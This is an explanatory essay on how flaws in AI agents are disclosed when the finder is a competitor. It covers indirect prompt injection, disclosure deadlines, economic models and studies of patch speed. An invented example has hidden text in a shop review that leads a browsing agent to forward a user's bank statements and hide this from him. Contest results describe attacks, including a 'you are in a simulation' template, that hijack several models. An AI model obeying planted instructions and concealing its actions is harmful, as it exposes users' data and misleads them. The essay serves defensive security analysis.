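# Disclosure of security flaws in AI agents when the finder is a competitor

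## How flaws in AI agents are found, reported and published

A company that builds an AI agent may test a competitor's agent and discover that an outsider can take it over. It can report the flaw privately to the competitor and wait for a repair, publish the details immediately, or keep quiet. Publishing immediately warns the competitor's customers but also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw. The choice may affect the company's own sales, so it has a conflict of interest when deciding what is best for the competitor's users. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes how engineers at Brave, a browser company, faced this decision in July 2025, when they found such a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser while comparing it with their own planned agent.

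Software makers and security researchers were arguing over this decision long before AI agents existed, and they developed a routine for it. Much of that routine also applies to agents, but parts of it rest on assumptions about software that do not hold for them.

### Agents and how an attacker hijacks them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes actions for a user, such as browsing, sending mail or running code. The agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, views web pages and clicks and types in them much as the user would, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It can do this inside accounts where the user is logged in, so it acts there with the user's authority.

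Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker. In an invented example, a man asks his agent to compare tent prices at three shops while his mailbox is open in another tab. A customer review on one shop's page ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to search the mailbox for bank statements, forward them to a certain address, and leave this step out of the answer. The man cannot see the instruction, but the agent reads it along with the prices, forwards the statements and returns a table of tents. The attacker only had to write a review, and never touched the man's computer or learned his password.

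SQL injection, a similar weakness in older software, lets an attacker type a database command into a form on a web page and have the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what is command and what is data, so that nothing a visitor types can count as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that agents have no such protection because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no firm boundary between them. David C thinks the problem may never go away entirely and would rather limit the damage, for instance by keeping powerful tools away from an agent while it reads mail from strangers. OpenAI, which has a product to defend, also considers a complete solution unlikely.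 *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Finders usually follow coordinated disclosure. The finder (the person or organisation that discovers the flaw) first tells the vendor (the company or project responsible for the product) privately, then publishes after the flaw is fixed or an agreed or announced date has passed. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has served since 1988 as a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps set publication dates.

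Suppose someone discovers the tent attack. To confirm it, the finder should do only enough to show that the flaw is real, by forwarding a dummy message from a test account rather than anyone's real bank statements. On Monday, 1 March, the finder sends the vendor a private report that describes the flaw and how to repeat it. Such a report usually also names a publication date. Finding the right channel for it can take some effort. Only 46 of the 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of disclosure policies, clearly addressed the reporting of AI vulnerabilities.

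In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the American cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner organisations suggest that the vendor acknowledge a report within two to three business days. The vendor then checks that the attack works, judges how serious it is and prepares a fix. CISA wants the developers to look for other flaws of the same kind at the same time. The vendor shares the fix with the finder, who tries the attack again. If the attack now fails, the two sides agree on a date and publish.

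Finally, the flaw gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own number. The vendor often assigns the number itself, and the vendor, its customers and the press use it to make sure they are talking about the same flaw.

The time between the private report and publication is the disclosure window. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* sets the centre's own target at 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, and gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range. Under the 45-day target, the tent attack would be made public on 15 April. CERT/CC treats these figures as a starting point for negotiation. It may also publish early if attackers are already using the flaw, because they are not bound by any agreement between the finder and the vendor.

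A flaw remains dangerous after publication until users install the fix. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap, and it can be long. Opponents of publication quoted in eWeek's *When to Shed Light* raised the example of the Slammer worm, which spread through a flaw in SQL Server 2000 that Microsoft had already patched. Careful administrators can use a published description to learn what to install, but attackers can also use it to target systems that haven't been patched.

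### Publishing at once, or never

Some finders refuse to wait and choose full publication, also called full disclosure. They release everything immediately, including a working attack, and the vendor hears of it at the same time as the public or less than a day before, according to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*. The best-known defence of the practice is *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier. He argues that insecure software mostly hurts its users, while the vendor suffers chiefly from bad press and will pay for repairs if the press is bad enough. By his account, vendors ignored private reports for years, then dismissed public warnings without details as "theoretical", and began to repair flaws only when researchers published full details. Schneier accepts that giving the vendor a head start is a good idea,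 provided that the finder can still threaten full publication, because he thinks coordinated disclosure depends on that threat.

The opposite of full disclosure is permanent secrecy. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) reported that Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, had that year called the publication of flaws "information anarchy" and argued that everyone would be safer if researchers stopped handing weapons to hackers. Pete Lindstrom of Spire Security went further in eWeek, arguing that advocates of full disclosure did more harm than good and that skilled people would do better to design defences than to look for flaws.

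These positions depend on how fast vendors repair a flaw that nobody threatens to publish and how often someone else independently finds the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. People can try to measure both. Secrecy protects users if attackers seldom rediscover what researchers find, but it mostly protects the vendor if they often do. Because attackers may rediscover a flaw, CISA warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk.

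One compromise is to announce that a flaw exists but withhold the details. CERT/CC advises against this ("Don't tease") because, in its experience, a skilled person who knows which feature has a flaw can find it. The advice probably matters even more for agents. An attack on ordinary software may take weeks of technical work to reconstruct, but someone who hears that a shopping agent follows instructions in customer reviews can try an attack right away by writing a review.

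### How agents differ from packaged software

Packaged software runs on the customer's machine, so a fix does nothing until the customer installs it. Many agents are hosted services that run on the vendor's own servers, where a fix reaches every user at once. For example, when OpenAI trained a new version of the model behind its browser agent to resist a new class of attacks, it rolled the model out to all Atlas users. Hosting nearly eliminates both the patch gap and the best reason for withholding details once the fix is in place.

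Hosting also weakens one argument against silent fixes, which are repairs a vendor makes without telling the public there was a flaw. CERT/CC argues, and CISA repeats, that users are much less likely to install a fix if nobody has told them what it is for, but users of a hosted service have nothing to install. People whose data was exposed would still want to know, and nobody outside the company can test the old version once the vendor has replaced it. Not every agent is a hosted service, either. People install coding agents on their own machines, and anyone can download an open-weight model and keep running an old copy for years.

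Attacks on agents are also unreliable. The same text may hijack an agent once and fail the next time, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. The fullest figures come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public contest where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so a real attacker's single attempt would probably be less likely to succeed. More relevant to disclosure, many of the successful attacks failed when the organisers later replayed them against the same models. Replays worked at least half the time even on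 the Claude and GPT models, which contestants found hardest to attack.

Suppose an attack on an AI agent works one time in twenty and each try is independent. A vendor that runs it ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and would need 59 tries to bring that chance below 5 percent. An attacker who plants the malicious text where 10,000 agents will read it can expect 500 successes. A vendor that cannot reproduce the attack may therefore reject a valid report in good faith, and one clean retest after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. Longpre and Appel recommend in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that reports of such flaws state how often the bad behaviour occurs.

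It is also hard to tell when an agent flaw is fixed. Correcting a faulty line of code usually closes the hole, but a vendor that teaches its agent to ignore the hidden sentence in the tent review may have stopped only that sentence. David C warns that there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack" so that it gets past a filter. Collecting more examples does not reliably help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. This makes the rule of publishing after a fix harder to apply. If the vendor can always say that the repair is under way or finished, the finder has to rely more on the date given in the first letter.

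One weakness may affect many vendors' products. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their test set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, and tried them on the other models. They succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes on nine models and in 21 of the 41 test scenarios. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) described four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, all through the same underlying flaw.

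Ordinary software products also share flaws, typically because they contain the same library, but their vendors can check whether they use it. With agents, someone has to run the attack to find out whether it works. A finder who tells one vendor and then publishes may give attackers a method that works against five others who haven't been warned. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting channels, whose forms ran from 7 fields to 53, and found that the finder must currently warn each vendor separately. The contest organisers, who faced the same problem with their own results, gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government AI institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all against the open-weight model Qwen, and none of these worked on any closed model.

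### Rival, interested and independent finders

A rival finder works for a company whose product competes with the flawed one. An interested finder's employer does not compete directly but gains from publicity, for example by selling a defence. The security company Rein Security was an interested finder when it announced that it had broken into a large retailer's AI shopping assistant, as SecurityInfoWatch reported in *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). Rein does not compete with the retailer, but the news was good advertising. An independent finder, such as a university researcher or a hobbyist, has neither stake but may still care about timing. CERT/CC sees reports pile up in the months before the big security conferences, where researchers want something to present.

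Discussions of independence in AI testing are usually about the risk that testers will go easy on the vendor. Longpre and Appel rank evaluators by their distance from the vendor, from in-house staff through paid contractors to outsiders with no contract. A rival would count as fully independent on that scale, but it might be too hard on the vendor. It could publish in the week of the vendor's launch, refuse an extension it would grant to anyone else, or describe a minor flaw as a catastrophe. Since different products can share a weakness, it could also quietly fix its own agent and then publish the vendor's failure as though no other product were affected.

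However, if Schneier is right that vendors respond to embarrassment, a competitor is a useful finder, because no one has more reason to embarrass the vendor. Rivals know the technology and can pay people to test it. They also have to expect the same treatment in return. CERT/CC describes disclosure as a game "played over and over", and a company that publishes a competitor's flaw without warning may later need that competitor to be patient about a flaw of its own.

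CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* advises vendors to presume benevolence, because whoever takes the trouble to report a flaw probably wants to reduce the harm. This is good advice when the finder is a stranger with nothing to sell. When the finder is a competitor, the presumption may be right about the engineers who found the flaw but give the vendor little insight into the managers who choose the publication date.

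## What economic models say about deadlines and rival finders

Delaying publication of a flaw makes the repair cheaper for the vendor but leaves its users exposed for longer. Economists began to model this tradeoff in the 2000s. Their models show what the right delay depends on, though none gives a correct number of days, and they can be used to work out how a competitor would choose differently from a neutral body.

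### Why the best deadline is usually neither zero nor unlimited

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents the model that later writers usually start from. In the model, a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, learns of a flaw and gives the vendor a protected period, after which it will publish the flaw. The vendor knows the publication date and decides when to release its patch. Attackers may find the flaw on their own before publication, which reveals it to all of them.

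A fast patch costs the vendor more than a slow one, because it has to pay overtime or take programmers off other work. Delay mostly costs the users, who suffer the attacks. The vendor feels only part of their losses, through lost sales and bad press. In symbols, a vendor that releases its patch after τ days, under a protected period of T days, tries to minimise

C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

where C is the cost of patching, which falls as τ grows, L is the users' expected loss, and λ is the share of that loss that comes back to the vendor. The public body wants to minimise C(τ) + L(τ, T), which counts the whole loss. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes the same gap in software that vendors ship with known flaws: the vendor decides how many to repair, the users carry the risk, and the price of the software doesn't reflect it.

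An example with invented figures shows how the threat of publication can speed up a patch. Suppose that finishing the patch one day sooner costs the vendor $20,000. While the flaw is secret, each day of delay costs users $50,000 in expected losses, and the vendor bears 30 percent of that. Finishing a day sooner would benefit society overall, but it would save the vendor only $15,000, so the vendor doesn't do it. Once the flaw is public, the expected loss might rise to $400,000 a day. Each day gained would then save the vendor $120,000, well above the $20,000 it costs. A vendor that knows the publication date in advance will try to finish before it, so the threat can work without being carried out.

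Arora, Telang and Xu conclude that vendors typically patch later than is best for society, and that the public body should shorten the protected period to hurry them. Sometimes the vendor then releases the patch on the day of disclosure. A period of zero is usually too short, because even the fastest vendor needs some days to write a patch, and users would face the higher daily loss during those days. With an unlimited period, the vendor faces no threat of disclosure and works at the pace that its 30 percent share of users' losses justifies. The case for a deadline weakens as λ approaches one, because a vendor that bears all of its users' losses already wants what the public body wants.

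In one extension of the model, the vendor chooses the patch's quality and users decide whether to install it. A longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. In another extension, some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off the affected feature. This gives the public body more leverage and lets it set a shorter period, but it can raise the total cost because users who can't apply the workaround are worse off.

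This reasoning assumes that publicity hurts the vendor enough to change its behaviour. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* disputes a related belief, that embarrassment pushes vendors to write more secure software. Rescorla found no good data for such an effect and some anecdotes against it. However, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that disclosure speeds up patches, which supports the assumption. Vendors may well fix publicized flaws faster without taking more care to prevent new ones.

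### Deadlines that backfire, and flaws that several vendors share

Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007), in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, compared telling only the vendor, telling the public immediately, and telling the vendor first and the public after a grace period. In their model, the best choice depends on how dangerous the flaw is before and after publication, the costs users face, and how much the vendor would gain from a patch. When only one vendor is involved, the best policy always produces a patch, but they say the threat of publication is not the reason. In some cases, the vendor will patch without a time limit.

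This challenges Schneier's view that private reporting works only because of the threat of publication. A deadline might backfire if the vendor can't finish a patch in time. Publication then damages the vendor's name whether or not a patch follows, and customers find workarounds or change products, so finishing the patch may no longer be worth the money.

Cavusoglu and colleagues also considered flaws that several vendors share, which are common among agents. Even the best policy cannot guarantee that every vendor will patch such a flaw. When it does get them all to patch, the grace period lies between the periods that would be best for each vendor alone. If one vendor alone should get 30 days and another 60, the joint deadline falls between the two. A finder whose attack works on six companies' agents therefore shouldn't simply wait for the last one to patch.

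Two other results from the model are relevant to competitors. Earlier discovery of a flaw always improves welfare, which is an argument for letting anyone search, including the vendor's rivals. But this result assumes that the flaw is then disclosed under the best policy, which a competitor might not choose. Giving selected users an early warning, before there is a patch, does not always improve welfare.

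### A worked example with rediscovery

The right window depends heavily on how soon attackers find the flaw. The simplest assumption is that they have the same small chance r of finding it each day. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), which models the rewards vendors pay for reports of flaws, assumes this of each hacker, so one who searches with effort μ finds the flaw within t days with probability 1 − e^(−μt). The rates of independent hackers add, so ten hackers at 0.002 each give r = 0.02.

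Suppose the vendor uses its whole window of T days and releases the fix on the day of publication. On day t, the probability that an attacker already has the flaw is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding this up over the window gives the expected number of days on which an attacker could use a flaw that users have never heard of:

expected hidden exposure = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

| Daily rate of rediscovery (illustrative) | 30-day window | 45-day window | 90-day window |
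|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.001 | 0.4 days | 1.0 days | 3.9 days |
| r = 0.02 | 7.4 days | 15.3 days | 48.3 days |

Neither rate was measured. The lower one means a 9 percent chance that attackers find the flaw within 90 days, and the higher one an 83 percent chance. At the lower rate, tripling the window increases exposure about ninefold, but only to four days. At the higher rate, a vendor that takes 90 days leaves its users exposed for more than half of that time.

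A shorter window always looks better under this formula because it assumes that a fix is ready whenever the window ends, which is often untrue. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, Google took a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 to fix flaws in its Chrome browser that outsiders reported, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. Under a 30-day limit, more than half of the outside reports would have become public before Google had a fix, unless the limit made the programmers work faster.

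If a vendor needs at least 45 days to fix a flaw but will take 90 if allowed, a 30-day deadline leaves 15 open days, when every attacker knows the flaw and no fix exists. At r = 0.001, the 30-day deadline beats a 90-day one only if an open day does less than about a quarter of the harm of a hidden one. That is hard to believe, even though users who know of a flaw can take precautions. At r = 0.02, the 30-day deadline wins unless an open day is more than 2.7 times as harmful as a hidden one. A 45-day deadline beats a 90-day one at both rates, and also beats a 30-day one if an open day is at least about half as harmful as a hidden one. The best deadline is therefore close to the earliest date the vendor can meet. The finder seldom knows that date, and the vendor has a reason to overstate it. A competitor that builds a similar product may be able to estimate it better than most finders.

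### How AI changes the sums

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions under which a deadline protects users. Attackers must not know about the flaw yet, the vendor must patch it before attackers rediscover it, and attackers must take longer to turn a released patch into an attack than users take to install the patch. Landolt and colleagues think AI weakens all three, because many people can now easily find the same flaw and the time from patch to working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

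The last of these conditions matters little for a hosted agent, which has almost no patch gap, but the other two matter a great deal. Attacks on agents are easy to try, so r is probably closer to the higher rate in the example than to the lower one, at least for simple attacks. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, releasing an update reveals the flaw to attackers, and this can be the best policy only when unknown flaws are easy for them to find. When flaws are hard to find, the update may reveal one that attackers would never have looked for.

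The deadline models also assume that a patch is a definite event, but for an agent it rarely is. A strict deadline therefore gives vendors an incentive to block only the reported wording of an attack.

Models of a single flaw also leave out the other reports waiting for repair. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) warns that when AI finds flaws faster than vendors can repair them, backlogs grow and vendors get worse at sorting the urgent reports from the rest. A team that can fix five flaws a week and receives 200 reports on one day, each with a 90-day deadline, will fix about 64 in time. The other 136 will become public without a fix, even though each deadline was reasonable by itself. A competitor with a good search tool could overload a vendor this way while following every written rule.

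### When a competitor chooses the date

In the model of Arora, Telang and Xu, a public body sets the disclosure deadline. In practice the finder often sets it, and the finder may sell a competing product. Economists do not appear to have published a model of that situation, so the analysis below extends the models above and draws on related work on competition. It is an argument about incentives and doesn't show that any company has acted on them.

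Even a competitor that cares about the vendor's users exactly as much as CERT/CC does would publish too early by the model's standard if it gave no weight to the vendor's costs. At CERT/CC's preferred date, one more day would reduce the vendor's costs by as much as it would increase the harm to users. The competitor counts only the harm to users, so it picks an earlier date.

A competitor may also gain customers by disclosing a flaw. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) models companies that compete for users while hackers choose whom to attack. In the model, a company's market share rises with its security. Customers who learn that the vendor is insecure may therefore move to the competitor, and more of them will probably move if they find out before the flaw is fixed. The gain may not last, though. If the vendor responds to the disclosure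 by investing in security, Arce's model implies that this gives the competitor a reason to spend more on its own defences.

Bad news about one agent can also put people off all of them. Suppose the vendor has 600,000 users and the competitor has 200,000. A report drives away 5 percent of the vendor's users, or 30,000 people, and a third of them switch to the competitor. The competitor gains users overall only if fewer than 10,000 of its own, or 5 percent, give up on agents. If instead a company with 600,000 users exposes a flaw in a product that has 50,000, the same percentages bring it about 830 new users, and it ends up with fewer users than before if just 0.14 percent of its own leave. On these invented figures, a small company has much more to gain from embarrassing a large one than the reverse, and a market leader has a reason to keep quiet about flaws in any company's agent.

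Indirect prompt injection is especially likely to damage trust in AI agents as a whole, because every agent is vulnerable to it in some form. A competitor that wants the vendor's customers has to persuade them that only the vendor has the problem. The easiest way to do this is to leave its own agent out of the report.

But fear of retaliation can deter a company from ambushing a rival, because disclosure is what CERT/CC's *Response Pacing* calls a "repeated game". Under a standard condition from game theory, an ambush is unprofitable if g is less than δℓ/(1 − δ), where g is the gain from one ambush, ℓ is the yearly loss from retaliatory ambushes, and δ is the weight the company gives to next year relative to this one. Suppose the gain is $2 million and the yearly loss is $500,000. If δ = 0.9, the future losses are worth $4.5 million and the ambush is unprofitable. If δ = 0.7, they are worth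 about $1.2 million and the ambush is profitable. A start-up that may run out of money within a year has a low δ. A security firm with no agent of its own has little to fear from retaliation in kind, whatever its δ.

The same fear can make competitors too lenient with each other. Two companies that know of flaws in each other's agents may keep extending each other's deadlines, or never publish at all. This would look like courtesy to outsiders, but it would harm the companies' users.

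Competitors also choose whose product to search. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) uses game theory to model how honest and malicious hackers choose which systems to examine. In the model, closed systems are harder to examine than open ones, but malicious hackers gain more from a flaw and so are more willing to make the effort. They are therefore more likely to be the first to find flaws in closed systems than in open ones. Most hosted agents are closed, because outsiders can't inspect the model or the code around it. A competitor gains commercially from finding a flaw, on top of whatever an honest finder would earn, so it may search closed products that independent researchers leave alone. This is a strong economic argument for welcoming rival finders. But they will search where the commercial gain is greatest, perhaps in the market leader's product in the month before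 their own launch, and users of other products may be in more danger.

A security report from a competitor can still be believable. *Comparative Advertising as a Signal of Quality* (2009) models a new company whose quality customers don't know, facing an established one whose quality they do know. The new company can advertise in general terms or claim to be at least as good as the established one. The comparison is riskier because the established company can sue over a false claim, and that risk can make the claim more convincing. A security report can be convincing for a similar reason if somebody neutral repeats the attack and publishes the result, because the competitor would then have a lot to lose by inventing a flaw. It would have less to lose by overstating the danger, which depends more on judgement, and nothing to lose by leaving out what it knows about its own product.

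### What bias would look like from outside

These incentives predict behaviour that outsiders could look for. Each kind also has an innocent explanation.

| Behaviour | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Early publication | The windows and extensions the finder gives competitors and other vendors; how close publication falls to a product launch | Attackers were already using the flaw |
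| Exaggerated severity | The finder's description and the success rate when someone else runs the attack | The attack works only some of the time, so honest testers get different results |
| Selective targets | All the products the finder tested, including those that passed, and the ones it wrote about | Its engineers know the competing product best |
| Silence about its own similar flaw | Results of the same attack on the finder's own agent, and the date of any repair there | Its agent really did resist the attack |
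| Undue patience with a large competitor | Extensions for that competitor and for vendors that cannot retaliate | The repair was harder |

A single case rarely shows whether a finder treats competitors worse than other vendors. If a finder normally grants extensions to half of those who ask, its refusal of one competitor is almost no evidence of bias. If it treated competitors like everyone else, it would refuse five in a row only about 3 percent of the time. Making this comparison requires a record of the finder's dealings with all vendors, including those it doesn't compete with, and often only the finder has a complete one.

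Selective reporting is easy to miss because every published report may be true. Suppose a company runs the same 100 attacks on its own agent and on two competitors' agents, and each agent fails four times. If the company publishes only the larger competitor's four failures, readers will conclude that one product is dangerous and the other two are safe. A list of everything the company tested would correct that impression.

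Silence about the finder's own agent is the hardest to detect. To check whether that agent had the same weakness, an outsider must run the attack before the finder fixes the weakness, but outsiders usually don't learn of the attack until the report comes out.

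## Studies of how disclosure affects the speed of patching

Arora, Telang and Xu argue for a deadline on the assumption that vendors patch faster when they face publicity. Researchers have tested that assumption on flaws from the early 2000s, and Google and Anthropic now publish running records of how vendors handle the flaws the two companies report to them. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary software, and none of it comes from an experiment.

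### The main study and its hazard rates

The best-known test of how disclosure affects patching speed is by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, who presented it at a conference in 2006 and published a journal version in 2010. The 2006 paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued flaws. The data cover 2001 to 2003, according to a blogger who later reanalysed them.

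These studies use survival analysis, a method that comes largely from medicine, where it tracks how long patients live after a treatment. Here it tracks how long a flaw lasts before the vendor releases a patch. Some flaws still have no patch when a study ends, and dropping them would make vendors look faster than they were. A survival model includes these flaws and counts each as having lasted at least until the end of the study.

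The model estimates a hazard rate, here the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't already done so. A vendor with a steady 2 percent chance each day will take 50 days on average. The 2006 version found that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch, which multiplies the hazard rate by 2.37. In this example, disclosure would raise the daily chance to about 4.7 percent and cut the average wait to about 21 days.

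The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, puts the increase at "nearly two and a half times". This is almost certainly the same estimate as the 137 percent increase, or one very close to it, because an increase of 137 percent multiplies the original figure by 2.37. In the 2006 version, instant disclosure brings a patch forward by almost 29 days. This matches the saving in the example, but the number of days saved depends on how long the vendor would otherwise have taken. The same ratio saves about 35 days for a vendor that would have needed 60, and only six for one that would have needed ten. The ratio is therefore the better figure to apply to other kinds of software, if either can be applied.

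For the journal version, the four researchers repeated the analysis on a second public data set and got consistent results. In both versions, open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and vendors patched severe flaws faster than mild ones.

They also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC did not handle. They suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis of the flaws. If so, a coordinator can speed up repairs without threatening vendors. But CERT/CC may also have taken on flaws that vendors would have hurried to fix anyway, and a severity score wouldn't capture everything that made a flaw urgent. Krishnan worked at Carnegie Mellon, which also hosts CERT/CC. This is no reason to reject the result, but it would be good to see researchers elsewhere replicate it.

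### A reanalysis that points both ways

The four researchers released their data, which The Shape of Code used in a 2016 blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* The post begins with a simple comparison in which public flaws went unpatched for longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about, the opposite of the published result. It attributes this to finders' tendency to report dangerous flaws privately and to vendors fixing those flaws first.

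There may also be a mechanical reason. Suppose a finder plans to publish a flaw on day 30, but the vendor releases a patch on day 5. The flaw then counts as never public before its patch. This puts more quick patches in the secret group, even if secrecy did nothing to speed them up. A careful analysis avoids this by treating each flaw as secret until the day of publication and as public from then on.

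The post then fits a Cox model, a standard survival model, to 2,242 records that include 2,081 patches. It adjusts for severity, year, vendor size and whether the software is open source. It concludes that vendors took 35 percent longer on average to patch privately reported flaws, which would support the published study.

The post's own numbers don't support that conclusion. In a Cox model, a positive coefficient means that the event comes sooner, and the post's average coefficient for private reporting is positive. Under the usual reading, vendors patched privately reported flaws at a 35 percent higher rate than public ones. The effect also varies by year. For a flaw of average severity, the coefficients imply that privately reported flaws had 2.8 times the patch rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 result agrees with the published study.

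By the post's own account, the model fits poorly, and a revised version changed the 35 percent figure to 63 percent. The post therefore can't be treated as independent confirmation of the original study. It doesn't overturn that study either, which also used a second data set. But the same records can give a different answer if severity, timing or the year is treated differently, so the figure of 137 percent is less certain than its precision suggests.

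### Competition, regulation and the kind of harm

A vendor may also hurry because another company has the same flaw. If the other company patches first, attackers learn where to look and the slower vendor looks careless. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, tested this by comparing flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. They distinguished affected companies in the vendor's own market from those in other markets, and found evidence that both had an effect.

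A vendor can't lose customers to a company in another market, but that company can still expose a shared flaw by releasing its own patch. The effect from these companies therefore suggests that some of the pressure that looks like competition may be fear of early disclosure.

The study concerns competitors that share a flaw, but a competitor that finds a flaw only in someone else's product has nothing to patch, so it isn't racing the vendor. For agents, which often share weaknesses, the study gives some reason to warn all the affected companies at once, since each will know that the others are working on a fix.

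More competition doesn't always lead to faster patches. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied web browsers, which are free to use and earn money through advertising. An early version of the study covered flaws from 2007 to 2016 and found that vendors responded faster in a more concentrated market, though the effect was weaker when one vendor was too dominant. Browsers are probably a closer match for AI agents than most software from 2001, because a few large companies make them and compete more on quality than on price.

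In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found that vendors were faster to patch flaws that let an attacker read or alter data than flaws that let an attacker knock a system offline. They built a survival model with data from the National Vulnerability Database (the American government's catalogue of flaws), the government's computer emergency team and vendors' websites. The typical attack on an agent makes it leak mail or take actions its user didn't ask for, so the flaws behind it belong with those that vendors patched faster.

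Temizkan and colleagues also found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. They see regulation as a way to move vendors toward what is best for society. When competitors disclose flaws, a legal duty to repair would have an advantage over embarrassment, because it applies no matter who found the flaw or what the finder stands to gain.

### Fix times under Project Zero's deadline

Google's Project Zero team looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Google competes with Apple, Samsung and Microsoft, so the team often finds flaws in competitors' products. It has given vendors 90 days to repair a flaw, with some exceptions, and it records how long they take.

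Schoen (2022), writing for the team, counted 376 reports under the 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 (93 percent) and declined to fix 14. Of the 11 still open, eight had passed the deadline. Schoen warned that the samples were small and that researchers' choice of targets could affect the figures as much as changes in vendors' behaviour.

The latest figures are in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a log of reports from 2026 that the team last updated on 3 November. Vendors had fixed 57 of 107 reports, in a median of 42 days. This median somewhat understates how long vendors take, because 44 reports were still open and within their deadline, and the slow ones among them will raise it. The 46 reports that were at least 90 days old are a fairer measure, and vendors had fixed 37 in time and three late, with six still open.

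| Record | Reports old enough to judge | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed later | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, June to December 2025 | 38 | 24 (63%) | 13 | 1 |
| Project Zero, 2026 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 | 6 |

The row for 2025 comes from Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, as it stood in March 2026, and leaves out one report that ended without a fix date. The two lists cover different products, which may partly explain why vendors seem to have become faster. The 2026 list includes nine reports to Linux and to FreeType, a small open-source font library whose maintainers fixed each flaw within four days. Without those nine reports, the 2026 share falls to 76 percent, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

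Release calendars also affect these times. On 6 October 2026, Samsung's mobile division fixed five flaws that Project Zero had reported between 21 July and 3 August. The fix times range from 64 to 77 days only because the reports arrived on different days. Microsoft's two fixes in the 2026 log both came out on the second Tuesday of a month, its regular day for security updates. If a company releases patches only on certain days, we can't learn much from a deadline about how fast its programmers work.

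The log is also evidence about whether a competitor can treat rivals fairly. Five of the six overdue reports concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and the oldest of those had been open for 231 days. A team that wanted to make Google look good would be unlikely to publish this. The log shows how long each vendor took, so outsiders can check whether the team gave Apple less time than Google. It doesn't explain why the team chose to examine one product and not another, and bias in that choice would be harder to detect.

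Project Zero's record can't show what its deadline achieves, because the team has no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Fixing one flaw quickly may also delay the fix for another. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that when the team consulted vendors about shorter deadlines, they feared that programmers would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe flaws that had no deadline. They also thought some vendors might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet. Of the 57 fixes in the 2026 log, 38 took more than 30 days, the limit the team plans to reach in 2028.

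### Anthropic's ledger of AI-found flaws

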